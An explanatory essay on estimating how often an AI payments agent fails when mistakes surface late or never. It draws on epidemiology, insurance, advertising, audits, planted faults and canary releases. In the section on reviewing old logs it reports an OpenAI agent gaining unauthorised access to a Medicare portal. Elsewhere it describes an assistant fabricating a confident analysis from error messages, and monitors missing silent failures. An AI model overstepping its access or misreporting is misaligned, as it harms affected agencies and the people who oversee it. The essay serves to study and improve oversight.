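Faster growth can nearly cancel the benefit of a larger record. Nishiura and colleagues calculated how deadly swine flu could have been, using only cases up to late April 2009, when nobody in the United States or Canada had yet died of it. The United States had 42 cases in the period they used and Canada had 91. Without a correction for the delay before deaths, those counts would rule out fatality ratios above 6.9% and 3.2%, respectively. But they estimated that cases were growing by 30% a day in Canada and 18% in the United States, so a larger share of Canada's cases were too recent to show whether the patient would die. After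 the correction, the American cases count as about 13 and the Canadian ones as about 16, which raises the upper bounds to 21.2% and 16.8%.

The growth formula is also somewhat optimistic if delays are more regular than an exponential distribution implies, and a fixed delay is the worst case for a given mean. *Potential Biases in Estimating Absolute and Relative Case-Fatality Risks during Outbreaks* gives an example with a fixed delay of three weeks and a doubling time of two weeks. The outbreak grows by a factor of 2^(3/2), or about 2.8, before a given death enters the data, so only about 35% of the eventual deaths have been counted at any moment. Exponential delays with the same three-week mean would give 49%.

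Counting only the actions whose outcome is already certain can also give a wrong rate, and Britton and Scalia Tomba show why. In the Ebola data they use, patients who died did so an average of nine days after their first symptoms, while those who recovered took 17 days. The resolved cases therefore include too many deaths, and if the true fatality ratio is 70%, this method overstates it by about 5% of its value. With supplier payments, the method would probably understate failures instead, and the error could be much larger. If the accounts department marks a payment as "settled" when the bank confirms the transfer the next day, successes resolve in a day while mistakes take a month.

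### Estimating the delay

Every figure above depends on F, and a clean record has no failures to estimate it from. If the mean delay is 15 days, the 600 payments count as 341 and the bound is 0.88%. If it is 60 days, they count as 128 and the bound is 2.3%.

Delays matter more when the record is young. When the United States had 399 confirmed swine flu cases and two deaths, the crude fatality ratio was 0.5%. Nishiura and colleagues corrected this ratio for a range of plausible delays and got estimates from 0.81% to 4.48%. They applied the same range of delays to Canadian data from almost six weeks later, when fewer of the cases were recent, and got estimates only from 0.16% to 0.22%.

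The director could look at mistakes that the clerks made before the agent arrived, or at mistakes by the same agent in another company, but she would have to be careful how she used the dates. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways in which recent data can be incomplete. Right censoring means that the researcher knows a case has begun but hasn't followed it long enough to see how it ends. The payment log is right-censored because it lists every payment, including those whose outcome is still open. Right truncation means that a case enters the data only once its final event has happened, so the slow cases are missing. A list of known mistakes is right-truncated because a mistake is added only when somebody finds it.

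Mistakes that surfaced quickly are overrepresented on such a list. Suppose another company has run the agent for 30 days and found several mistakes, and that the true mean delay is again 30 days. A mistake from day 25 can be on the list only if it surfaced within five days, and the average delay among the listed mistakes would be only about 8.5 days. If the director used that figure and assumed exponential delays, she would count her own payments as 436 instead of 221 and get a bound of 0.69% instead of 1.4%. Her correction would remove only a small part of the error caused by the delay. *Estimates of the severity of coronavirus disease 2019* describes the same two errors early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Crude fatality ratios were too low because many patients' outcomes were still unknown, and corrected ratios could also be too low if researchers didn't account for the missing longer delays.

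The problem became familiar during the AIDS epidemic. Kalbfleisch and Lawless (1991), in *Regression models for right truncated data with applications to AIDS incubation times*, describe it as arising whenever researchers start observing people at the second of two events and learn the date of the first afterwards. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* applies the same reasoning to side effects, since these databases include only patients who have already had one.

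Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, review the remedies. If the analyst assumes that delays follow a known type of curve, they can divide the probability of each observed delay by the probability that the delay would have been short enough to observe. A short delay in an old case is then stronger evidence that delays are usually short than a short delay in a recent case, where a longer one could not yet have been observed.

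Another method needs no assumption about the curve, and insurers use a version of it. An insurer must set money aside for claims that are "incurred but not reported", meaning that the accident has happened but no claim has arrived yet. To estimate how many there are, it arranges the known claims in a triangle by the date of the accident and the length of the delay. The director could do the same with her clerks' old mistakes. Suppose that at the end of April she finds these:

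| Month of payment | Found in the same month | Found 1 month later | Found 2 months later | Found 3 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| February | 4 | 4 | 3 | – |
| March | 3 | 3 | – | – |
| April | 4 | – | – | – |

She starts with the longest delay, three months, which only January's payments are old enough to show. One of January's ten mistakes took that long to surface, so she estimates that 90% surface within two months. Of the 20 mistakes in January's and February's payments that surfaced within two months, four took the full two months and the other 80% were quicker. Of the 22 mistakes in payments from January to March that surfaced within one month, half took the full month.

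Multiplying these shares gives the delay distribution. An estimated 36% of mistakes surface in the same month (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5), 72% within one month and 90% within two. Simple counts of the 31 mistakes in the table would have given 48%, 84% and 97%. She can also use the corrected shares to estimate how many mistakes are still missing. April's four known mistakes are probably about 36% of an eventual 11. Doing the same for February and March brings the estimated number still to surface from these four months to about 11, on top of the 31 she knows about.

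The top row is the weak point because the 90% figure comes from ten mistakes in January, and every later step multiplies it. Seaman and colleagues warn that having few cases with the longest follow-up makes the whole estimated curve unreliable, and they advise choosing a shorter maximum delay then. Charniga and colleagues also warn against overcorrecting by adjusting separately for right truncation and epidemic growth, which counts some of the missing cases twice and makes the estimated average delay too long.

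The agent's mistakes may also differ from the clerks'. A clerk may mistype an amount, which a supplier notices at once, while the agent may put a plausible payment against the wrong invoice. Companies in online advertising have far more data than the director does, yet *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues, 2021) reports that delays there differ between advertisers, can change over time, have long tails and often fit no standard curve. The director would do well to calculate the bound with several delay distributions and rely on the longer ones.

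### What advertisers do with silence

Advertisers want to predict which users will buy something after seeing an advertisement, but no one tells them when a user has decided not to buy. If a user hasn't bought anything yet, advertisers have to judge whether a purchase is still coming. *Display advertising* (2017) reports that the delay can range from a few milliseconds to months.

*Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) estimates the chance of a purchase together with its likely delay. A user who has bought nothing long after the predicted delay counts as a non-buyer. If it is too early to tell, the model gives the lack of a purchase little or no weight.

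The same reasoning gives the chance that an apparently clean payment is in fact wrong:

e × (1 − d × F(a)) / (1 − e × d × F(a))

Suppose an agent gets 1% of its payments wrong, and the delay before a mistake is noticed is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days. If people eventually notice every mistake, the chance that a payment with no reported mistake is wrong falls from 1% on the first day to 0.05% after 90 days. If they notice only half, the chance is still 0.53% after 90 days and never drops below 0.5%. The director should therefore not count a payment as correct just because it is old and no one has reported a mistake, unless she has good reason to think that people eventually notice nearly all mistakes.

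Advertisers can fit such a model because they see many purchases, each with its own delay. The director's record contains no mistakes, so she has to supply both the delay and the detection probability herself.

### No failure, not yet or never noticed

She would see a clean record if the agent made no mistakes, if its mistakes took longer than a month to surface, or if nobody ever noticed them. She can't tell from the record which of these happened, because e, d and F affect it only through their product.

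One agent might get 0.1% of payments wrong, with people eventually noticing every mistake, while another gets 5% wrong but people notice only one mistake in 50. If mistakes take 30 days on average to surface, each agent has an 80% chance of a clean record on day 30. By then, the first agent will have made fewer than one mistake on average, and the second 30. More payments don't help the director tell them apart, because on any later date the director can expect to have heard of the same number of mistakes by either agent.

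The ambiguity remains even when failures do appear. Britton and Scalia Tomba's formula for the crude fatality ratio multiplies the chance of death by a factor for the delay, so many combinations of the two fit the same data. *Estimating the case fatality ratio for COVID-19 using a time-shifted distribution analysis* explains that steady exponential growth makes them especially hard to separate. Shifting an exponential curve sideways has the same effect as stretching it upwards, so a longer delay looks just like a different fatality ratio. In early March 2020, one group assumed delays of one, three and five days for Italy and got fatality ratios from 3% to 13%.

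Seaman and colleagues prove a more general result. If some delays are longer than the observation period, the data show how the shorter delays are distributed but not what share of all delays they make up. Any share between 0 and 1 is consistent with the data. Fitting a smooth curve gives an estimate only by extending the curve beyond the data, and even a perfect fit to the observed delays doesn't show that the extension is right. They give the example of very ill COVID-19 patients whom ventilators keep alive for a long time. These patients form a second group of late deaths that a curve fitted early would miss. In accounting, the equivalent might be a mistake that only the annual audit can find.

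A mistake that nobody ever notices can be treated as having an infinite delay. No record is long enough to show what share of mistakes are never noticed, so d has to come from another source, such as an audit that rechecks a sample of old payments against the contracts.

Until she has such evidence, even a modest doubt about d can make the count useless. Suppose the director thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that nobody in the company would ever spot a missed discount. Then even if the agent missed every discount it was offered, there would be at least a 10% chance of a clean record. That is above the 5% cut-off, so the bound can't exclude any failure rate, whether the agent has made 600 payments or 600,000. She would learn more from checking one contract than from another year with no reported failures.

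### When a log records too little detail

A log can also correctly record which actions failed but omit necessary detail about how they failed. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, by Salako and Muhammad, studies a monitor in a self-driving car that can allow a manoeuvre or intervene. The monitor can fail by intervening when there is no danger or by allowing a dangerous manoeuvre. The paper examines what happens when the log records that the monitor failed but not which of these errors it made.

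In their example, which again uses conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor starts 90% confident that the monitor fails no more than about once in nine billion decisions, and must reach 95% confidence that its failure rate is within an agreed limit. As long as the monitor never fails, the assessor needs the same number of failure-free decisions with or without the missing detail.

Suppose the monitor fails for the first time after about 900 billion clean decisions. An assessor who takes the type of failure into account then needs about ten trillion more clean decisions to return to 95% confidence, roughly a thousand times as many as an assessor who ignores it. This assumes she can rule out the possibility that the monitor practically never fails in one of the two ways. If she can't, no number of clean decisions will restore her confidence.

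A good monitor might almost never make a particular kind of mistake, in which case seeing that mistake is strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. An assessor who knows only that "a failure" occurred misses this evidence, because even a good monitor occasionally fails in some way. Her calculation is cautious about the prior, but that caution applies only to the data and model she used. When she doesn't know the types of failure, Salako and Muhammad advise her to calculate her confidence for every possible combination of types and use the lowest.

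These gaps are large partly because the example's reliability targets are extreme and the method is deliberately harsh, so the director shouldn't expect to need a thousand times more payments. But she can easily have the log record the type of each mistake. "One payment corrected" could mean a duplicate that the supplier refunded or a transfer to an account the agent had no reason to trust.

Salako and Muhammad assume that somebody has correctly judged whether each decision was right, and say they don't model uncertainty about those judgements. Their reassuring result for clean records depends on this assumption, which doesn't hold for the director's 600 payments. Those payments count as clean only because nobody has reported a problem. If one of them was wrong, she is already in the harder situation that follows a first failure, even though her log contains no failures.

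## Monitoring downstream effects to find late failures

The director can't tell from a clean record how many mistakes went unnoticed, but she can arrange for people to notice more of them. Someone has to track each payment after the agent makes it and link later events, such as a refund or a complaint, to the original payment. She also has to test this monitoring, because if it misses every failure, the record will look as clean as if the agent had never failed.

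### From the payment to its outcome

The clerk took four days to trace the duplicate payment to the agent because nothing on the supplier's statement showed who had made the transfer. A tag would remove most of that delay. The payment software can give each transfer a unique number and write it into the bank reference, the ledger and the agent's log, so the clerk can look up any payment a supplier asks about. The tag should also show which version of the agent and its instructions produced the payment, since payments made under old instructions are weaker evidence about the current agent.

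Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) argue in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that deployers should keep the agent's whole trajectory (its reasoning, tool calls and their results) because many failures are visible nowhere else. They note that a long trajectory can exceed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them irrelevant to any given failure, so they want searchable logs in a standard format. For payments, the most important thing to keep is the invoice as the agent received it, because without it nobody can work out later what the agent should have paid.

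Missing tags distort the results. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, identified AI-written code in public software projects by the traces that coding tools leave in a project's history, such as the tool's name in the author field. Two of them checked a sample of 100 changes and confirmed that all 99 they could still open were AI-written. But this method misses AI-written code that carries no trace. Similarly, an agent's payment without a tag looks like a clerk's, so any mistake in it counts against the clerks.

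The company then has to follow every payment for the same length of time, say 90 days. Otherwise, older payments will seem worse than newer ones because people have had longer to find mistakes in them. If the delay before someone notices a mistake is exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days, the company would catch 21% of the mistakes that people ever notice by following payments for one week, 37% in two weeks, and about 95% in 90 days.

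During those 90 days, the clerk collects reversals (refunds and credit notes), complaints (a supplier chasing an unpaid invoice) and corrections (a ledger entry that moves a payment from one invoice to another). Corrections are the easiest to lose, because a conscientious clerk may fix the entry and move on. The reason for each of these matters too. In the personal-assistant system that Wu studied, a daily digest failed two days running, and the alert read only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway". The digest failed because a backup provider's free quota had run out, but three pieces of software had each passed the error on with less detail. A ledger note that reads "credit received, £400" also leaves out the cause.

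Wu also recommends that an alarm never depend on the thing it monitors, after a nine-hour outage in which three separate alarms failed. A company could easily break this rule by letting the payments agent answer the accounts department's email, because suppliers' complaints about the agent would then go to the agent itself.

Even a complete set of complaints needs a baseline. If duplicate payments double in a month, the agent may have got worse, or a large supplier may have started sending every invoice twice. Comparing the agent's payments with those made by clerks that month would help to show which, if the clerks deal with similar suppliers and people check both sets of payments equally closely. If everyone is suspicious of the agent, people will find a larger share of its mistakes, and it will look worse than the clerks even if it isn't.

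*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same difficulty at a software company that gave its developers AI coding tools. Early adopters had already been far more productive than their colleagues. The study therefore compares each developer's output with their own earlier output, and uses the colleagues only to allow for changes that affected everyone. The director could likewise compare each supplier's error rate before and after the agent took over its invoices. She should collect the earlier figures while she still can. By the end of the study, AI tools were writing about 90% of the company's code changes, which left little other work for comparison.

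### Early measures and how they mislead

Ninety days is a long time to wait, so organisations look for a proxy measure, an early sign that stands in for the eventual outcome. The trouble is that the signs that arrive first tend to reveal the least:

| Sign | When it arrives | Duplicate payment | Payment booked against the wrong invoice | Missed discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The bank accepts the transfer | Next day | Not visible | Not visible | Not visible |
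| The supplier complains | Days to weeks | Seldom | Usually, once the other invoice is overdue | Never |
| The clerk reconciles the supplier's statement | Month end | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Someone checks the payment against the contract and the ledger | Whenever someone does it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The company that He and colleagues studied openly used the number of merged pull requests as a proxy. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked the engineers to double that number. A pull request is a proposed code change, and merging it means accepting it. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Over the final year, output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3.

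Quality appeared to hold up. Developers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Within 7 or 14 days after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the code.

But a merge depends on the reviewer's judgment, and the way pull requests were reviewed had changed. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human-written comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. A steady merge rate under weaker review doesn't show steady quality. Open-source projects have a similar problem. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests that people write with AI are closed without explicit review, and that developers with little stake in the code get theirs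 approved faster than core members do.

Reverts are better evidence, but they happen only after someone notices a fault. Growth also lowers the measured revert rate, as He and colleagues point out, because this month's reverts mostly undo changes from earlier months, when fewer changes were made. The company's volume of pull requests grew 3.1-fold in a little over a year, doubling about every 250 days. By the same formula used for an agent with a growing workload, an average delay of one month before a revert would lower the measured rate by only about 8%, but a six-month delay would lower it by a third.

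He and colleagues call these measures "short-horizon proxies" and reasonably conclude that quality didn't suddenly drop, though problems that develop more slowly remain possible. If AI-written changes had been breaking things within days, reverts would probably have risen. But a fault that takes two months to cause problems would not have shown up in the 14-day comparison.

The director can test a proxy on old payments whose outcomes she already knows. Suppose suppliers complained within a week about only three of the clerks' 31 known mistakes from January to April. Early complaints would then have a detection probability of about 10%, and 600 payments without one would count as about 58 payments with known outcomes. Even 10% is probably too high, because some of the clerks' mistakes have not been discovered yet.

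### AI-written code after several months

Liu and colleagues followed code for much longer. They collected 302,600 AI-written changes from 6,299 public projects and ran static analysis, which scans code for known bad patterns without running it, on each file before and after the change. They found 484,366 new issues. Most (89.3%) were "code smells", which make code harder to maintain but don't break it, while 6.0% were errors that could make a program fail and 4.7% were security weaknesses. They then checked whether each issue was still present in the latest version of the project.

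Overall, 22.7% of the trackable issues were still in the code. A maintainer of one project removed an unused variable the next day. In another project, an AI tool wrote code with an undefined variable that crashed the program whenever that part ran, and the bug took 42 days to fix. The same tool had written a web request with no time limit in December 2024, and that was still in the code when the study ended.

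An issue's age made little difference to whether it remained. Of the issues less than three months old, 21.3% remained, compared with 22.8% of those more than nine months old. If developers kept finding issues at a steady rate, the oldest would be nearly gone. The figures suggest instead that developers remove most issues within weeks and leave the rest indefinitely, in which case the leftover issues would be more like silent failures than late ones. But the evidence is weak, because each age group comes from a different period and mix of projects and tools, and the two groups in between had rates of 19.4% and 28.2%.

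The other 77% doesn't give a detection probability either, because an issue also disappears when a developer deletes the file for an unrelated reason. The scanning is also imperfect. Two of the researchers checked 99 issues by hand and found that about 86% were real, and that the study had correctly recorded whether they survived in about 85% of cases. The study tracks only AI-written changes, so it can't show whether issues in human-written code disappear sooner. It does show that two weeks is too short a follow-up for software.

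### Failures that pass the tests

In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for failures that the usual tests miss. They gave 150 programming tasks to seven agent frameworks, the software that organises a language model's work into steps and roles. SecurityEval, a set of prompts that ask for secure versions of insecure code, supplied 85 of the tasks, and CVEfixes, a collection of real repairs to known vulnerabilities, supplied the other 65. They discarded 20 runs that produced no valid output, which left 1,030 traces.

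They define a silent failure as a patch that parses correctly and passes the available functional tests but is still insecure. To find these, they ran a security scanner and scored how easily an attacker might exploit the code. These checks flagged 252 patches that had passed the tests, and a manual review confirmed 170 of them as silent failures, or 16.5% of all traces. In one typical case, the agent added a length check and renamed some variables but left the dangerous command in place. In some of the frameworks, one agent reviews another's work, but these reviewers rarely caught the problem.

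The 16.5% rate is not a reliable estimate for other settings, because all seven frameworks ran GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, and Bai and colleagues chose the later tasks to fill gaps in their classification. The count also leaves out any failures that both the scanner and the score missed, because people reviewed only the flagged patches. The tests missed all 170 failures but a deeper check found them, so the study is better evidence about what tests overlook than about what a well-monitored company would never discover.

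Wu's 22 incidents come from a system in daily use. The one that went undetected for the shortest time, 13 hours, began when the assistant saved some notes under a filename that the surrounding software reserved for its own use. The software then instructed the assistant to answer every message with a code meaning that nothing needed attention, and removed that code before delivering the replies. The user received blank replies, although every component was working as designed.

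In another incident, a language model received error messages instead of news items. It wrote a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the system sent the analysis to the user in a routine digest. A payments agent could similarly give a plausible explanation for a transfer that it based on a badly scanned invoice. Someone who reads only the explanation would have no reason to check the invoice.

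People found most of these incidents by reading the output, and tests found almost none. Wu concedes that the result for tests is partly circular, because a failure that a test caught early never became a silent incident. Nobody independent checked how the owner and the AI model had classified the incidents. Still, the owner spent half an hour a week reading the system's messages as a user would, and kept finding problems that the automated checks had missed. The director could do something similar with little effort by having someone read a few complete payment files each week.

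Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, examined 36 public incidents from court documents, regulatory filings and similar sources, and found that 53% were discovered only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks or months later. That figure depends on one author's classification and covers only incidents that were publicised. They include the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was not an AI agent. Bajaj also draws a more useful distinction between failures that no available data could reveal and failures that the right check would reveal. The missed discount is of the second kind, because the company has both the contract and the payment on file.

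It is often better to check the result than the process. Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, describe a fault in software that passes requests between applications and AI models. When two requests for the same conversation arrived together, one could erase part of the other's history, yet every request reported success. They noticed the fault only because a separate measure of conversation coherence had fallen. Both work for a vendor and they describe only five faults, but the point also applies to accounting. A supplier's statement shows whether the company still owes money, which the bank's confirmation of a transfer does not.

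### Going back over old logs

Checks mostly find the kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of. Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place beforehand could have caught them. Those checks would have caught none outright and given partial warning of two. For 12 of the 15, nobody had considered checking that aspect of the system. The checks Wu added afterwards would have blocked at least half of the failures of the same kind in 13 of the 15 cases.

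When the company finds a new kind of failure, it should search for it in the whole record as well as in future payments. Suppose that on day 45 someone happens to notice that one of the 600 payments missed a 2% discount. The clerk writes a search that compares each payment's date and amount with the contract terms. It finds the known mistake and no others, and the director has reason to think that it catches 90% of missed discounts. Before the search, the 600 payments provided almost no evidence about how often the agent misses discounts, but now they count as 540 checked payments. With one failure instead of none, the 3 in the rule of three becomes about 4.7, so the upper bound on the rate of missed discounts is 0.88%. The company can run this search only if it kept the invoices and the contract terms.

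OpenAI found one incident this way, by rereading old records. On 18 June 2026, one of its agents gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, and staff there read the email the next day.

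Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) summarises OpenAI's own account, a post called "How we will do better for Australia". The company says it found the activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs after a separate incident in July. It wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and it now says it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

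The email came 84 days after the incident. Finding the problem took about eight weeks, and telling the agency took another four. A count of OpenAI's trouble-free runs in July would have included this one, although the evidence was already in the logs. Without the July incident, that evidence might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The finance director can avoid a delay like the last four weeks by asking to hear about suspected mistakes before the investigation is finished.

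### Random audits

This monitoring doesn't show how many mistakes it misses. The most direct way to find out is to pick some payments at random and check each one fully against the invoice, the purchase order, the delivery note, the contract and the supplier's statement. A payment that passes counts in full toward the track record, however likely or unlikely it was that someone would otherwise have noticed a mistake in it.

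If 60 audited payments are all correct, the upper confidence bound on the agent's failure rate is 4.9%. If 150 are all correct, it is 2.0%. Both bounds are higher than the director's original 0.5%, which assumed that she would hear of every mistake. For missed discounts, which hardly anyone would report, the 60 audits provide more evidence than the other 540 payments combined. For mistakes that people notice half the time, after an average of 30 days, the audits raise the effective record size from 110 to about 159 and lower the bound from 2.7% to 1.9%.

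At half an hour each, 60 audits take 30 hours. Auditing two of each day's 20 payments would yield 60 audits in a month and 150 in 75 days. To reach 0.5% by audits alone, the company would need 598 clean audits, which is almost the entire record.

A clean audit shows that the failure rate is low, but the director can't use it to estimate the detection probability, because it found no mistakes that the ordinary monitoring could have caught or missed. If the audit instead finds six mistakes and the clerks already knew about two of them, her estimate is one in three, but with so few mistakes the 95% interval runs from 4% to 78%. She might learn more from auditing the clerks' old payments, which she knows contain mistakes, provided that the agent's mistakes are about as easy to notice.

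The method relies on the auditor choosing payments at random. If the auditor picks the files that are easiest to complete, or only the largest payments, the bound applies only to payments like those. The method also assumes that the auditor catches every mistake. If the auditor catches only 80% of them, the 4.9% bound rises to 6.1%. A payment also can't be fully audited until all its documents, such as the supplier statement, have arrived.

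### Planted faults

The company can also make some mistakes on purpose and see who notices. Wu does this with every new automated check, by causing the problem it should catch. One such test set off no alarm. The investigation showed that 67 of the system's 827 checks had been running empty pieces of code for months, and because they reported a pass each time, their results could not have revealed the fault.

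For the payments agent, a colleague could set up a dummy supplier whose bank account belongs to the company, then add 20 wrong payments to the month's work. If the director hears about 15 of them, she can estimate the detection probability at 75% and be 95% confident that it is at least 54%. If she hears about all 20, she can be 95% confident that it is at least 86%. To show with the same confidence that it is at least 95%, she would need to plant 59 wrong payments and hear about every one.

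With the cautious figure of 54% and the same 30-day average delay, the 600 payments count as about 120, so the bound is 2.5%. Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so in the worst case she can be only 90% confident in the result.

The company can also use planted faults to measure the delay. The colleague knows the date of every planted fault, including those nobody has found yet, so the list includes the slow cases that a list of discovered mistakes leaves out. If the company counts the days until the director hears about each fault, the measured delay includes the time taken to notice the fault, trace it and report it.

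The method assumes that planted faults are as hard to spot as real ones, but they are probably easier. People plant the mistakes they can think of, and most of Wu's incidents were of kinds nobody had thought of. Clerks who know about the test may also look harder while it lasts. If the colleague planted duplicates, the result is therefore best read as the probability of detecting duplicates, not mistakes in general.

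### Overlap between two detectors

If two people search the same payments independently, the overlap between their findings shows how much each misses. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many of the next catch are already marked.

Suppose the month-end reconciliation finds 20 mistakes in the clerks' old payments, a separate review of the ledger finds 12, and 8 appear on both lists. The reconciliation caught 8 of the 12 mistakes that the review found, so its detection probability is about 67%. The review caught 8 of the 20 that the reconciliation found, or 40%. The estimated total is 20 × 12 / 8 = 30. Together, the two methods found 24 different mistakes, so about 6 remain undetected and the combined detection probability is 80%.

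This calculation needs no planted faults or perfect auditor, but it needs mistakes, so it can't be applied to the agent's clean record. It also assumes that the second method is equally likely to catch a mistake whether or not the first caught it. In practice, both methods tend to catch obvious mistakes and miss subtle ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated detection probability too high. If the clerks had also missed 30 discounts that neither method could detect, the true total would be 60 and the real detection probability 40%, but the estimate would still be 80%. The estimate will be too low if the clerk corrects each mistake as soon as the reconciliation finds it, because the later review then has fewer mistakes left to find.

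For payments, a supplier's statement is a better second detector than an AI model, because another company prepares it from its own books. Wu tried a language model that read the previous day's messages and looked for faults. It found real problems, including a fabrication, but it had bugs of its own and once reported a complete message as cut off. More seriously, a model used as a checker may miss the same things as the agent. In the study by Bai and colleagues, 107 of the 170 silent failures were on tasks where at least three of the seven frameworks had left the same kind of weakness. All seven used the same model and nearly the same instructions, so the study can't separate the model's influence from that of the tasks. But the result is enough reason to doubt that a checker built on the agent's own model would be independent.

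## Staged rollouts and canary releases

Audits and planted faults help the company find the agent's mistakes, but only after the money has left the bank. A staged rollout limits how much money can leave before the company finds a mistake. The company lets the agent handle a small share of the payments without approval, checks the results, and then either increases the share or returns to the old arrangement.

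Software companies have long released new versions in stages. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter on site reliability, traces most of the company's incidents to new software or changed settings. It advises engineers to try each change on part of the live service for a limited time before deciding whether to continue. This is called a canary release, after the birds that coal miners carried because gas overcame the birds first.

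### From shadow mode to full launch

Shadow mode comes before the canary. The agent works on real inputs, but software records its proposed actions instead of carrying them out. The clerk would handle each invoice without seeing the agent's proposal, and someone would investigate every difference between her decision and the agent's. Google describes a similar technique for web services, called teeing, in which the new version receives a copy of the live traffic and the system discards its responses or compares them with the real ones.

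Shadow mode moves no money, so the company can run it for months. It can also test the agent on old invoices, whose late failures have mostly surfaced. But agreement shows only that the agent and the clerk made the same decision, and both may have missed the same discount. Google also warns that teeing doesn't adequately reveal the risks in systems where one action affects the next. A shadow agent works from a ledger of the clerk's payments, so it never has to deal with the results of its own payments. The company must also be certain that the agent can't reach the bank. Google's chapter mentions a billing system that might respond to artificial test traffic by charging real customers.

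For the payments agent, the whole sequence might look like this:

| Stage | What the agent does | What the company measures | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | Proposes payments while the clerk makes them | Differences from the clerk's decisions | The head of accounts |
| Canary | Sends 5% of payments without approval, up to a fixed value | Wrong payments in the canary and in a comparison group | Any clerk, or the payment software at a preset limit |
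| Wider stages | Sends 25% without approval, then more | The same, plus late mistakes from the canary | Any clerk, the software, or the finance director, who approves each step |
| Full launch | Sends everything without approval except a small comparison group | The same, for as long as the comparison group lasts | Any clerk, the software or the finance director |

From the canary onwards, the company can roll back, which here means requiring the clerk's approval again.

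Large software companies automate much of this. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes a central Google service that analyses key measurements during a change, after which the rollout can continue, be reversed or wait for a human. *Introducing Kayenta* (Kaul and Phillips) presents an open-source tool that Google and Netflix developed from Netflix's internal canary system. Kayenta tests each measurement separately and combines the results into a score from 0 to 100. A good score continues the rollout, a marginal one can send the decision to a person, and a bad one triggers a rollback.

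### Comparing like with like

A canary needs a comparison group that runs at the same time. Google warns that comparing a service before and after a change is risky, because time is one of the biggest sources of variation. Results from a canary that starts on a Monday would differ from the previous weekend's even if the new version changed nothing. Accounting work also changes in the last days of the month.

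The company also has to count failures in the two groups separately. In Google's worked example, the new version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, so the overall error rate is 1%, which could be mistaken for noise. An engineer who checks each version's error rate separately sees the 20% immediately.

Kayenta compares the canary with a freshly started copy of the old version, which Kaul and Phillips call the baseline. Servers that have been running for weeks would be a poor comparison because newly started software behaves differently for a while. For payments, the equivalent baseline is the payments that the same agent prepares in the same weeks but the clerk still approves.

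The canary and comparison groups can affect each other. If a supplier sends an invoice twice, one copy may land in the canary group and the other in the comparison group. If the agent pays both, the duplicate payment can't be attributed to either group alone. Assigning all of a supplier's invoices to the same group solves this but leaves fewer independent tests.

Kayenta runs inside Spinnaker, a tool for releasing software. Spinnaker's *How canary judgment works* lists the labels that each measurement can receive, including "Pass", "High", "Low" and "Nodata", which means there is too little data for a comparison. A team can also mark a measurement as one that must have data. The finance director could use the same distinction. A count of zero complaints after one day would normally receive a "Pass", although complaints take days or weeks to arrive. She should have the software treat any payment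 younger than the usual failure delay as missing data, so that the canary can't pass just because complaints haven't arrived yet.

### Checking the results repeatedly

People monitoring a canary release check it often so that they can stop it as soon as it goes wrong. But an ordinary statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has that chance only if it is used once, and each further check raises it. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) reports that developers at Netflix kept repeating Kayenta's tests, which were designed to be used once, in the hope of catching faults early.

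In 100 simulated canary releases, the old and new versions were identical, and each test checked for a difference after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 pairs. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the simulations, while the paper's own sequential test raised none.

A sequential test keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5% however often people check the results. One simple method divides the 5% among the checks, giving the nth check a share of 6/(π²n²). The first check has a 3.04% chance of a false alarm, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%, and the chances add up to 5% over an endless series of checks. Lindon and colleagues use a more efficient formula, but it also requires stronger evidence at each check than a single-use test would. With 1,000 observations, its margin of error is about twice as wide, so the same precision needs roughly four times as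 much data.

The test also needs a way to end when nothing is wrong, or a sound version would stay in the canary stage indefinitely. The developer states in advance the largest difference that would not matter, and the test ends once the data rule out anything larger.

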